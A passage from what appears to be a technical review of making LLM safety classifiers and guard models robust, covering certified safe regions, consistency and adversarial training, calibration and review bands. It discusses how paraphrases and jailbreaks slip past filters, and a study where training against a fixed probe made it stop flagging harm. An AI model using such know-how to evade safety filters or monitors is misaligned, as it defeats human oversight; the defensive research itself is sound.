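| GPT-2, 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2, 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
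| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |
| BERT, 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT, 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |

BERT reached full coverage only at a threshold of 0.13, where its precision was 63%, meaning that 37% of the texts it flagged were benign. At a threshold of 0.48, its coverage was 55%. BERT's mixture had a single cloud, and a normal distribution that fits both coverage figures must be centred on a score of about 0.5. The typical toxic text in this model therefore scores barely above the 0.48 threshold, so a small rewording could move it below.

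The coverage figures may not be accurate. Llama's classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in the small test, but its coverage calculated from the mixture is 80%. If the true rate were 80%, the chance of catching 100 randomly chosen texts out of 100 would be about 2 in 10 billion. Either the 100 texts were unusually easy or the mixture fits badly. A poor fit is plausible because Kezins and colleagues had too few texts to estimate how Llama's 4,096 coordinates vary together, so they treated them as unrelated within each cloud. The share of the 10,000 texts that score above the threshold would estimate coverage without assuming any bell curves.

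BERT's 100% for the mixture is also rounded, since at least one of the 10,000 toxic texts scored 0.070 and would be missed at a threshold of 0.13. A threshold that catches every text in a sample of 100 can easily miss some in the next 10,000.

The largest gap is that the proof covers only the final linear step and doesn't limit where the transformer maps a reworded prompt. Even a box that passed would therefore guarantee nothing about paraphrases of the texts whose representations fall inside it.

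### Learning the shape of the safe region

A developer can learn the region's shape from both harmful and benign texts, whereas a box drawn around known harmful examples ignores where the benign texts are. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) does this with a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. Each face is a linear probe with its own threshold. A text counts as safe only if it is on the safe side of every face, so different faces can respond to different kinds of harm.

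The polytope can also correct the model as it generates text. When the activations leave the safe region, the method, SaP, searches for the smallest change that brings them back inside, and generation continues from there. Chen and colleagues tested this against nine kinds of jailbreak attack. The table gives the average attack success rate, and the accuracy of the polytope and an ordinary neural network of the same size when each is used only as a classifier.

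| Chat model | Attack success before | With SaP | Polytope accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

The polytope was a less accurate classifier than the ordinary network on all three models, but steering with it stopped more attacks. Scores on a general knowledge exam hardly changed. The results for Ministral need some caution, because Chen and colleagues found that its steered answers under attack were often incoherent. Such answers don't help an attacker, but they also aren't what a developer wants from a safe model.

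Using the polytope as a filter, to refuse requests it classifies as harmful, worked much less well on Ministral. The model's exam score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, presumably because the filter rejected many harmless questions. False alarms can go unnoticed with steering, since a small change to the activations may leave the answer unchanged, whereas a filter turns each one into a refusal.

A text inside the region has a certified radius equal to its distance from the nearest face. As with a single linear probe, that distance is measured in the model's feature space, not in words. Chen and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee of safety.

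Flat faces may also be the wrong shape. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) replaced them with cones, each enclosing harmful texts that lie in roughly the same direction. Across 14 categories of harm, a classifier with 36 cones was 95.6% accurate, compared with 94.0% for one with 36 flat faces. Some of the gain may come from putting all the directions on the same scale, which the polytope method did not do. A quarter of the cones also opened to their maximum angle, which made them flat faces. Cylinders were less successful. Three quarters shrank to a radius of zero, and on a smaller language model they did worse than flat faces in most of the categories tested.

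Uehara and colleagues also simplified the region by first training a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations so that only a few features are active at a time. With these features, two flat faces were enough for 12 of the 14 categories, whereas the original features often required many more.

All of these accuracies are for texts from the same collection as the training data, without any attacks. In a separate test of 482 prompts on Qwen2 1.5B, adding a polytope filter raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

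*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) allows curved boundaries and borrows a guarantee from control theory that engineers use to keep robots out of unsafe positions. Let b be a learned score of the model's activations that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The method lets b fall no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. If the multiple is 0.5, b may fall by at most 2 per step when it is 4 and by at most 1 when it is 2, so the activations approach the edge ever more slowly and never cross it. The calculation was 58 to 79 times faster than SaP's search. Tran and colleagues state that staying inside the learned region amounts to safety only if that region captures the property the developer intended.

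### Does a certificate make a filter secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because wrong verdicts can have certificates too. The operator therefore can't tell from a certificate whether an attack has already fooled the filter. Certificates may also help attackers, since anyone who can see the radius knows how far to move a prompt before it is worth searching for one that fools the filter. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing the radius only to people with trusted access.

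They also warn that a certificate under one measure of distance may give little protection under another. For example, with 4,096 activations, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 covers a simultaneous change of only 0.01 in each one, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can shift every activation by 0.02.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee makes a system safer than no guarantee, but they expect people to misread the word "guarantee" and neglect other defences. They call the likely result security theatre. They offer no data on how often this happens in organisations.

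A stronger reply is that a certificate makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can test them. Pratap and colleagues did this by taking the condition from each published theorem, predicting what the results would look like if an attack violated that condition, and only then looking at the data. A claim that a filter stopped 95% of the attacks in a test is harder to test this way because it doesn't specify which other attacks the figure should apply to.

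But the operator still has to know whether the assumption holds for the prompts that arrive, and a prompt doesn't show how the attacker made it. A certified rate is therefore useful only with its conditions. For example, "blocks 92% of AdvBench requests with up to 20 tokens added at the end" makes it clear that the guarantee doesn't cover a request rewritten as a story, while "certified at 92%" could easily mislead a buyer.

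## Training a classifier to give paraphrases the same score

In consistency training, the developer gives the classifier several paraphrases of a text and penalises differences between their scores. This limits how sharply the score can change only when the meaning stays the same, whereas capping the network's weights limits it for every change to the text, including changes that make a benign text harmful.

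Suppose a linear probe reads two activations. Paraphrasing moves a text by up to 4 units along the first, and turning a benign request into a harmful one moves it by 1 unit along the second. A probe with weights (0.3, 0.4) has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. A paraphrase can change its logit by 1.2, three times the 0.4 that separates the harmful request from the benign one. A probe with weights (0, 3) is six times as steep, but paraphrases don't change its logit, and the harmful request scores 3 higher than the benign one. An L2 penalty favours the first probe, while consistency training favours the second.

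Consistency training constrains the scores only on the paraphrases in the training set, so it provides no certificate. Only experiments can show whether the effect carries over to other wordings.

### One target for each set of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos, researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, tried this on guard models that judge a chatbot's responses. Their method has four steps.

1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, responds to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. It then paraphrases each response.
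2. The same model judges whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning, and the researchers discard those that it rejects.
3. The guard model scores every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), the reverse of a harm score.
4. The researchers combine the scores into one target for the set and train the guard model to move each score toward it.

The training loss is the average absolute difference between the scores and the target (an L1 loss). The method needs no human labels, but its target therefore depends entirely on the guard model's existing scores.

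Pinneri and Louizos compared three ways to choose the target. Suppose five versions of a harmful response have safety scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.98 and 0.99.

| Rule | Target | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.57 | Safe |
| Median | 0.40 | Unsafe |
| Skew-aware | 0.30 | Unsafe |

The skew-aware rule converts the scores to logits and checks whether they have a long tail on one side. Here the 75th percentile is 4.3 above the median and the 25th percentile is 0.4 below it, so the tail points toward "safe" and the rule uses the 25th percentile, 0.30, as the target. If the tail points toward "unsafe", the rule uses the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it uses the 40th.

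This rule, which Pinneri and Louizos call conservative, is conservative only when most versions already look unsafe. If five versions score 0.05, 0.1, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.97, where higher means safer, the target is 0.95. If the response is in fact harmful, the two low scores are correct, and training pushes the guard model to raise them toward 0.95.

### Why averaging made texts look safe

A classifier that gives every text a score of 0.9 has zero loss because its scores don't vary across paraphrases. Training with the mean as the target moved some guard models toward such uniformly high scores. A few very high scores can pull the mean above the threshold even when most versions score as unsafe, as in the table. The method also recomputes the targets from the guard model's current scores during training, so an upward shift in one round probably raises the targets in the next.

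Among texts with ambiguous scores, between 0.25 and 0.75, the three smaller guard models had an average flip rate of 3.2% with the mean and 31.7% with the skew-aware rule. Flip rates alone would make the mean look like the best choice, but some models trained on it no longer gave any of the test texts a score below 0.25. On BeaverTails, a collection of responses with human safety labels, accuracy fell by about 1% with the mean and rose by about 2.5% with the skew-aware rule. The fall is small, so the models trained on the mean hadn't completely lost the ability to recognise harm.

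### Flip rates and accuracy after training

The table shows the results with the skew-aware rule.

| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
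| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

These flip rates are not shares of all texts. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the texts into confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe, measured the flip rate in each group, and took the plain average of the three. For Llama Guard 3 8B before training, the three rates were 50%, 83% and 0.25%. A group with very few texts counts as much as a group with thousands. (The paper's three rates for this model after training average 27.8%, not 24.7%, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

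Splitting the texts at the 0.5 threshold is more informative because the two kinds of flip cause different problems. Among texts that a guard model flagged as unsafe, the flip rate fell in all six models, from 59–80% to 34–65%. But even after training, Llama Guard 3 8B passed at least one paraphrase for half the texts it flagged, so an attacker who can try several wordings would still have good odds. Among texts that a model scored as safe, the flip rate rose in five of the six, for example from 0.8% to 3.6% for ShieldGemma 2B. These flips mostly inconvenience ordinary users, and they remain rare. The comparison is imperfect because each model's own scores determine the groups, so the groups change with training.

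Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Pinneri and Louizos argue that such a gain requires a change in what the model has learned, since making its probabilities less extreme would leave every verdict the same. A simpler possible explanation is that training shifted all the scores toward "unsafe", which would raise the accuracy of a guard model that was too lenient. An operator could do the same by moving the threshold. Comparing the models before and after training at the same false-positive rate would show whether such a shift explains the gain.

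A classifier can be consistent without being accurate, as ShieldGemma shows. The 2B version had the lowest flip rate after training, but it classified only about 49% of responses correctly, when random guessing would get 50%. For the 9B version before training, the accuracy and F1 score together imply that about 42 percentage points of its accuracy came from one class and only about 5 from the other. It probably gave nearly every response the same verdict, so paraphrasing a response would rarely change the result.

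### Pirates, Shakespeare and bad paraphrases

The same language model wrote the training and test paraphrases, so the two sets may be worded in similar ways. Pinneri and Louizos therefore also tested four styles that were absent from training (Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk). The table shows the flip rates for texts that each model scored below 0.25 or at 0.75 or above.

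| Guard model | Confidently unsafe, before and after | Confidently safe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

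The paper concludes that the gains generalise to unfamiliar styles. This holds for confidently unsafe texts in all six models, but for confidently safe texts the flip rate rose in three. Before training, that rate was below 1% on ordinary paraphrases in every model, so an unfamiliar style is a far harder test than a reworded sentence.

Some of these flips may be correct. In one example, the original text says "Don't let anyone in" and the supposed paraphrase says "Prevent any unauthorized access", which has a different meaning because it lets authorised people in. Llama Guard 3 8B gave them safety scores of 0.21 and 0.90 before training, and 0.12 and 0.44 after. Another pair matches a formal sentence about people returning to "their respective national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country", a common xenophobic taunt. Before training, the model scored them 0.50 and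 0.02, which seems defensible.

Bad paraphrases matter more in training than in testing. If the paraphrasing model turns a harmful text into a harmless one, the L1 loss trains the guard model to ignore the difference it should detect. The filter may miss such cases, because the language model it uses often accepted sentence pairs that human raters didn't consider equivalent.

### The effect on calibration

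Consistency training also changed the guard models' calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A model that is 95% confident but right 70% of the time has an error of 0.25.

| Guard model | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.183 |
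| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.283 | 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.087 | 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.047 | 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.483 | 0.423 |

Pinneri and Louizos report a reduction of up to 40%, but the largest in their results is about 35%, and the average error across the six models fell by only 11%. The two Granite Guardian models, which had been the best calibrated, got worse. This may be because training pulled extreme scores toward the middle, which helps an overconfident model and harms one whose confidence was already about right. If so, the gain has little to do with understanding paraphrases, and a developer could get much of it by dividing the logits by a constant.

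### Training against the worst nearby input

Consistency training uses whatever paraphrases a language model happens to write. Adversarial training instead searches for the change that does the most damage and trains on that. In its standard form, the developer chooses the classifier's weights to minimise

average over training texts of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ],

where x is the text's representation, δ is a change to it and ε is the largest change allowed. The search for the worst δ is the inner maximisation.

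For a linear probe, the worst δ points straight toward the boundary and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖. If the margin is 3, ‖w‖ is 2 and ε is 0.5, the worst margin is 2, and the logistic loss rises from 0.05 to 0.13. Training can reduce this loss by increasing the margins or by making the probe less steep. For a neural network and a small ε, the worst loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the length of the loss's gradient at x. Adversarial training therefore limits the slope around each training text. It does little to limit the slope elsewhere, and even near the training texts the search may miss the worst δ.

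As with gradient penalties, many methods for text apply δ to the word embeddings. One of them, FreeLB, takes several small steps that each increase the loss, then updates the weights once using the gradients from all the steps. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) used three steps, with ε between 0.15 and 0.6 depending on the dataset. Each step requires another pass through the model, which slows training. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes a system for judging logical arguments, found that a consistency loss that needs less compute achieved exactly the same score as FreeLB on a small model. The task is unrelated to safety, but the result suggests trying the consistency loss first.

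In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tested a one-step version on small toxicity classifiers built from the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They trained the classifiers on human-written comments from Jigsaw or on statements from ToxiGen. An attack that replaces words with close substitutes had reduced every classifier's accuracy on the attacked texts to almost 0%. The table compares one-step training with data augmentation, which adds attacked texts to the training set.

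| Classifier and data | Ordinary accuracy: original, one-step, augmented | Accuracy on attacked texts: original, one-step, augmented |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 95.0%, 88.7% | 0.0%, 42.7%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 94.9%, 83.6% | 0.0%, 69.0%, 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 83.2%, 82.9% | 0.2%, 35.0%, 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 86.9%, 86.5% | 0.0%, 38.7%, 58.9% |

One-step training did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but its gains on Jigsaw could disappear with further training. BERT's accuracy on attacked texts dropped from 42.7% after its third pass through the training data to 10.9% after its fourth. RoBERTa's dropped from 69.0% to 12.4% between its first and second passes. The training loss kept falling and ordinary accuracy stayed above 93%, so a developer who watched only those figures would have missed the collapse. The table gives the best pass for each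 classifier, which makes the method look better than it is. Furniturewala and Zubiaga think the collapse happened because the Jigsaw classifiers rely heavily on one attention head (one of the many parallel attention units in a transformer), which then dominates the search for δ.

The high ordinary accuracy on Jigsaw is also less impressive than it looks, because only 7.9% of the test comments were toxic and a classifier that called everything harmless would score 92.1%. The researchers appear to have built the attacked texts against the original classifiers, so a new attack on the retrained classifiers would probably succeed more often.

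### Adversarial training with whole texts

Developers of chatbot filters more often train on complete attack texts, which can differ from the original by far more than a small δ. This no longer strictly limits the slope, but it keeps the inner search and the outer training. An early example, *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (Kim, 2023), trains a small safety classifier on automatically generated noisy dialogues and reports a drop of up to 60% in attack success rate. *DataSentinel* (2025) explicitly alternates the search and training steps for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the chatbot reads. Each round first finds the injected texts that best evade the current detector and then retrains the detector on them.

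In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a guard model on plain and disguised versions of both harmful and benign prompts. They report that it caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks and passed nearly all prompts in six benign collections. Disguising the benign prompts matters because the model could otherwise learn to treat an odd format as a sign of harm.

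Even a small number of attack texts may help. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that a guard model for specialised fields outperformed all the guard models it was compared with after its developers added 270 adversarial prompts to the training data. However, the program that wrote those prompts also wrote part of the test, so some of the advantage may come from the test's resemblance to the training data.

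Probes raise a different problem, because the activations they read can change. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a language model to produce answers that a probe would score as harmless. Harmful and benign answers stayed separable, but both groups of activations moved past a fixed probe's boundary, and the probe stopped flagging harm. Probes refitted during training kept working, and their weight vectors turned by as much as 90 degrees. A gentle slope would not have prevented the fixed probe's failure, because its boundary was in the wrong place.

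### Sharpening the boundary where the meaning changes

The methods so far make scores more alike. But the score should change steeply between the two texts in a minimal pair, which are similar except that one is harmful and the other benign. Training on both texts in such pairs teaches the classifier which small differences matter.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two guard models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, that the company Astroware AI trained on about 1.2 million synthetic prompts. The developers wrote a detailed list of harmful subcategories and required each one to have a benign counterpart that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose. For example, a harmful prompt might ask about accelerants to commit arson, while its counterpart would ask how fire investigators detect them. A classifier that relies only on the word "accelerant"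 would give both prompts the same label and so misclassify one of them.

These pairs are looser than true minimal pairs. The developers allowed the whole sentence to change so that the benign prompts would sound like real requests. The pairs therefore don't force the classifier to separate texts that differ by only one or two words.

The same training data also trains the classifier to be consistent. The developers applied disguises such as role-play, encodings and code blocks to both harmful and benign prompts, so that a disguise doesn't predict the label. For an earlier version, they had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the classifier became almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was harmful.

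On seven English benchmarks, the smaller model averaged an F1 of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guard models, which was almost nine times its size. It blocked 4.3% of benign prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger model averaged 92.1, but the report gives its corresponding error rates as 4.7% and 7.7% in one place and 3.5% and 9.6% in another.

The developers reviewed 1,420 of the errors and concluded that 77% of the apparently missed harmful prompts were benign. Correcting these labels would reduce the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. Some of their examples are persuasive, such as a request for a joke about men that a benchmark had labelled harmful. But they judged the labels by the same rules they used to generate the training data, so the corrected figure is not an independent measurement.

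The developers did not train a version without the pairs, so how much the pairs contributed is also unclear. They took the style of many training prompts from the training sets of WildGuard and ToxicChat, and the model's leads over competing models were among its largest on the test sets of both. Familiar phrasing might explain part of those leads. The source pool also contains about 21,000 records derived from *XSTest*, which would make that benchmark a poor test of whether the pairs reduced over-refusal.

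A separate multilingual benchmark gave much worse results on benign prompts. These are the figures for the smaller model.

| Language group | Benign prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

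Even in English, the model blocked benign prompts at five times the rate it did on the other benchmarks. The developers attribute the failures in Indic and Southeast Asian languages partly to a low share of harmful examples in their training data. The developers' figures don't support this, because the share was 29% and 30% for those two groups and 27% for the European group, which did best. Whatever the cause, the boundary the model learned from matched pairs in one set of texts was in the wrong place for another.

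### Pulling missed attacks toward detected ones

A developer can also reshape a classifier's activations directly. Zenity Labs' *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers*, an undated post by a security company about its own experiment, describes a method called Delta-sim. Delta-sim runs an existing classifier on a large set of attacks, then trains it to move the activations of the attacks it missed toward those of the attacks it detected. This resembles consistency training, except that the inputs may have little in common beyond being attacks.

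Zenity Labs used Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for prompt injections, and a public collection of 208,095 attacks. The original classifier detected about 30% of them. The company reports that after training, the classifier caught 1,826 of 1,841 attacks (99.2%) from the same collection that it had previously missed.

On other datasets, the new classifier had the highest AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text. But its calibration got worse, and some benign texts received extremely high scores. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier from the company ProtectAI detected more attacks. Zenity Labs recommends its method when people review the alerts, and advises caution when the classifier blocks texts automatically.

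The likely reason is that the method, as the post describes it, uses only attacks, so nothing in it stops benign texts from also moving toward the detected attacks.

A few benign texts must score higher than many attacks to produce the weak result at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Zenity Labs attributes the result to calibration, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the benign scores were merely too high, the operator could raise the threshold without missing any attacks, as long as the attacks still scored higher. Suppose 2 benign texts out of 1,000 score above every attack and the other 998 score below every attack. The AUC is 0.998, which looks excellent. But a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so the threshold has to be above at least one of those two texts, and the classifier detects no attacks.

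## Softer confidence and a band for uncertain cases

Softer confidence, the last of the four families, makes a classifier's extreme probabilities less extreme. The simplest version changes one number in a finished classifier. It can help an operator decide which verdicts to double-check, but it doesn't make the filter harder to fool.

### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Temperature scaling divides the logit z by a constant T, called the temperature, before converting it to a probability:

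p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 at temperature T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. With the threshold at 0.5, changing the temperature, like any rescaling of the logits, changes no verdicts, so an attacker needs the same edits as before.

Raising the temperature T can change verdicts if the operator keeps a threshold at a probability other than 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.2 at T = 1 and 4.4 at T = 2, so the filter would stop blocking a text with a logit of 4.

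Developers usually choose the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled texts the classifier hasn't trained on. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to a text's correct label. For a single text, −log(q) is 0.02 when q is 0.98 and 3.9 when q is 0.02, so a few confident mistakes can push the best T well above 1.

Label smoothing acts during training instead. It replaces each label y (1 for harmful, 0 for benign) with

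y′ = (1 − ε) · y + ε/2.

With ε at 0.1, the targets become 0.95 for harmful texts and 0.05 for benign ones. The ordinary loss on a harmful text keeps falling as its logit rises, so training keeps pushing the classifier toward greater confidence. The smoothed loss is lowest at a logit of 2.94 and rises beyond it.

Label smoothing changes the classifier's weights, so it can also move the decision boundary. The size of the loss gradient on a training text's logit equals the gap between the target and the predicted probability. For a harmful text with a logit of 8, that gap is 0.0003 under ordinary training and 0.05 under smoothing. Easy texts far from the boundary therefore influence its position more than they do under ordinary training, which can improve or worsen it. Smoothing also doesn't cap the slope, since the targets for a minimal pair are still 5.89 logits apart.

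### Measuring calibration

Softening is useful if it brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. The expected calibration error, the measure that Pinneri and Louizos used, is the sum of

(n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

over all confidence groups, where group m holds n_m of the N predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 800 predictions with an average confidence of 97% and gets 90% of them right. It makes another 200 at 70% and gets 65% right. The error is 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.066, or 6.6%.

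A filter can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If 40% of texts are harmful, a classifier that gives every text a 0.4 probability of harm is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish harmful texts from benign ones.

### How well calibrated are safety classifiers?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured nine guard models on twelve datasets and found six of them overconfident. The lowest average errors were 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge).

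Jailbreak prompts made calibration worse. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 69.3% on these prompts, compared with 30.8% on the responses to them. WildGuard's error on the prompts was 34.9%, even though its F1 was 92.8. If all of the prompts were harmful, that F1 means WildGuard caught about 87% of them and missed about 13%. Overconfidence on the missed prompts could then account for at most about 13 percentage points of the error, so WildGuard must also have assigned low confidence to many of the attacks it caught.

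The researchers tried three corrections that need no retraining. The table gives the average calibration error on prompts.

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

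Temperature scaling helped little here, probably because the researchers fitted T on *XSTest* and applied it to every other dataset. Fitting it on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better. Temperature scaling usually helped more when classifying responses, but it raised the error of MD-Judge, which wasn't already overconfident, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Contextual calibration gives the guard model a blank input, which should favour neither label, then divides each label's probability on a real input by that label's probability on the blank. WildGuard rated the blank 99.5% safe, so the correction in effect lowers its threshold for flagging a prompt from a 0.5 probability of harm to 0.005. Its error fell to 0.2% or less on two datasets that contain only harmful prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a mostly benign one, presumably because it was flagging nearly everything.

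Batch calibration corrects for the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled texts, which pushes the verdicts toward an even split. On one of the datasets that contained only harmful texts, it raised WildGuard's error from 4.4% to 25.2%.

Later results for temperature scaling look much better. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. Fitting one temperature per model, between 2.7 and 9.0, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. (At a temperature of 9, a logit of 4 becomes a probability of 0.61.) Hu fitted each temperature on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test data matched, unlike in most of Liu and colleagues' tests.

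The correction changed no verdicts, so Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 85% of benign texts. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful texts. Four dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models and raised fewer false alarms, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful texts.

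A different training method may also help. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe". Its logit is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Its calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for the guard model Qwen3Guard. The two models also differ in their underlying language models and training data, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

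### One input, fifteen instructions

A classifier's confidence can also depend on how the operator words the instruction. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven general-purpose vision-language models, none fine-tuned as guards, with 15 wordings of the same request to label an input safe or unsafe. The probability of "unsafe" for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the wordings, depending on the model and benchmark. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the model made more errors on the 10% of inputs whose probabilities varied most than on the 10% whose probabilities varied least.

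Averaging the 15 scores gave a lower negative log-likelihood than the best single instruction in 13 of the 14 combinations. Running a classifier 15 times takes a lot of compute, but averaging three scores typically achieved 60% of the full average's gain over a typical single instruction. With labelled data, a developer can instead choose one instruction and calibrate its scores. This worked better than a calibrated average on the benchmark that supplied the labels, but worse on the other benchmark for six of the seven models.

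Weng and colleagues found that the average of the scores was usually a better warning sign than their spread. If all 15 scores are 0.5, the spread is zero even though the scores favor neither class. If eight are 0.95 and seven are 0.05, the spread is large and the average is 0.53. Flagging inputs whose average is near 0.5 catches both cases. This rule was the best at picking out errors in 11 of the 14 combinations, and the spread was the best in 2.

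### The price of a review band

An operator can set two thresholds, allowing texts that score below the lower one, blocking those above the upper one, and handling those in the band between them differently. Texts in the band might go to a human reviewer or to a stronger classifier that is too slow to run on everything. The chatbot could also give a more cautious answer, such as general information without detailed steps.

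Suppose a filter receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Benign prompts have logits normally distributed around −6 and harmful ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 2. Assume human reviewers are always right.

| Review band (logits) | Prompts reviewed | Benign prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, threshold at 0 | 0 | 1,349 | 159 |
| −1 to 1 | 6,213 | 232 | 67 |
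| −2 to 2 | 23,173 | 32 | 23 |
| −3 to 3 | 67,422 | 3 | 6 |

At one minute per prompt, reviewing the narrowest band takes about 104 hours of work a day, and reviewing the widest takes about 1,124. Going from the second band to the third catches 17 more harmful prompts but requires more than 2,500 extra reviews for each one. Even in the narrowest band, 96% of the reviewed prompts are benign.

Temperature affects which cases fall in the band if the operator defines the band in probabilities. If the operator keeps the edges of the narrowest band at 0.27 and 0.73 and raises the temperature to 2, the band covers logits from −2 to 2 and the workload nearly quadruples. The filter misses fewer harmful prompts, but widening the band directly would have done the same.

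Calibrated scores should also predict how many of the reviewed prompts are harmful, but only if harm is as common as it was in the calibration data. On a test set like Hu's, where half the texts are harmful, a calibrated score of 0.88 means a text has an 88% chance of being harmful. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same score means a chance of about 0.7%.

### Three-way labels

Some guard models have a built-in middle category. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard, which labels texts as safe, unsafe or controversial. A controversial text is one whose safety depends on context or on whose policy applies. To create this label, the developers trained strict and loose classifiers by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then marked a text as controversial when the two kinds of classifier disagreed.

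An operator can then count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). In a test of the 4-billion-parameter model, the better mode depended on the benchmark.

| Version | F1 on Aegis (strict labels) | F1 on OpenAI Moderation (permissive labels) |
|---|---|---|
| No middle label | 86.1 | 70.2 |
| Middle label, strict mode | 90.9 | 67.9 |
| Middle label, loose mode | 75.3 | 80.2 |

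The version without a middle label might have gained as much from a separate threshold for each benchmark, but the report doesn't include that comparison. "Controversial" is also a label of its own rather than a range of probabilities, so a model can assign high probability to "controversial", or wrongly assign high probability to "safe".

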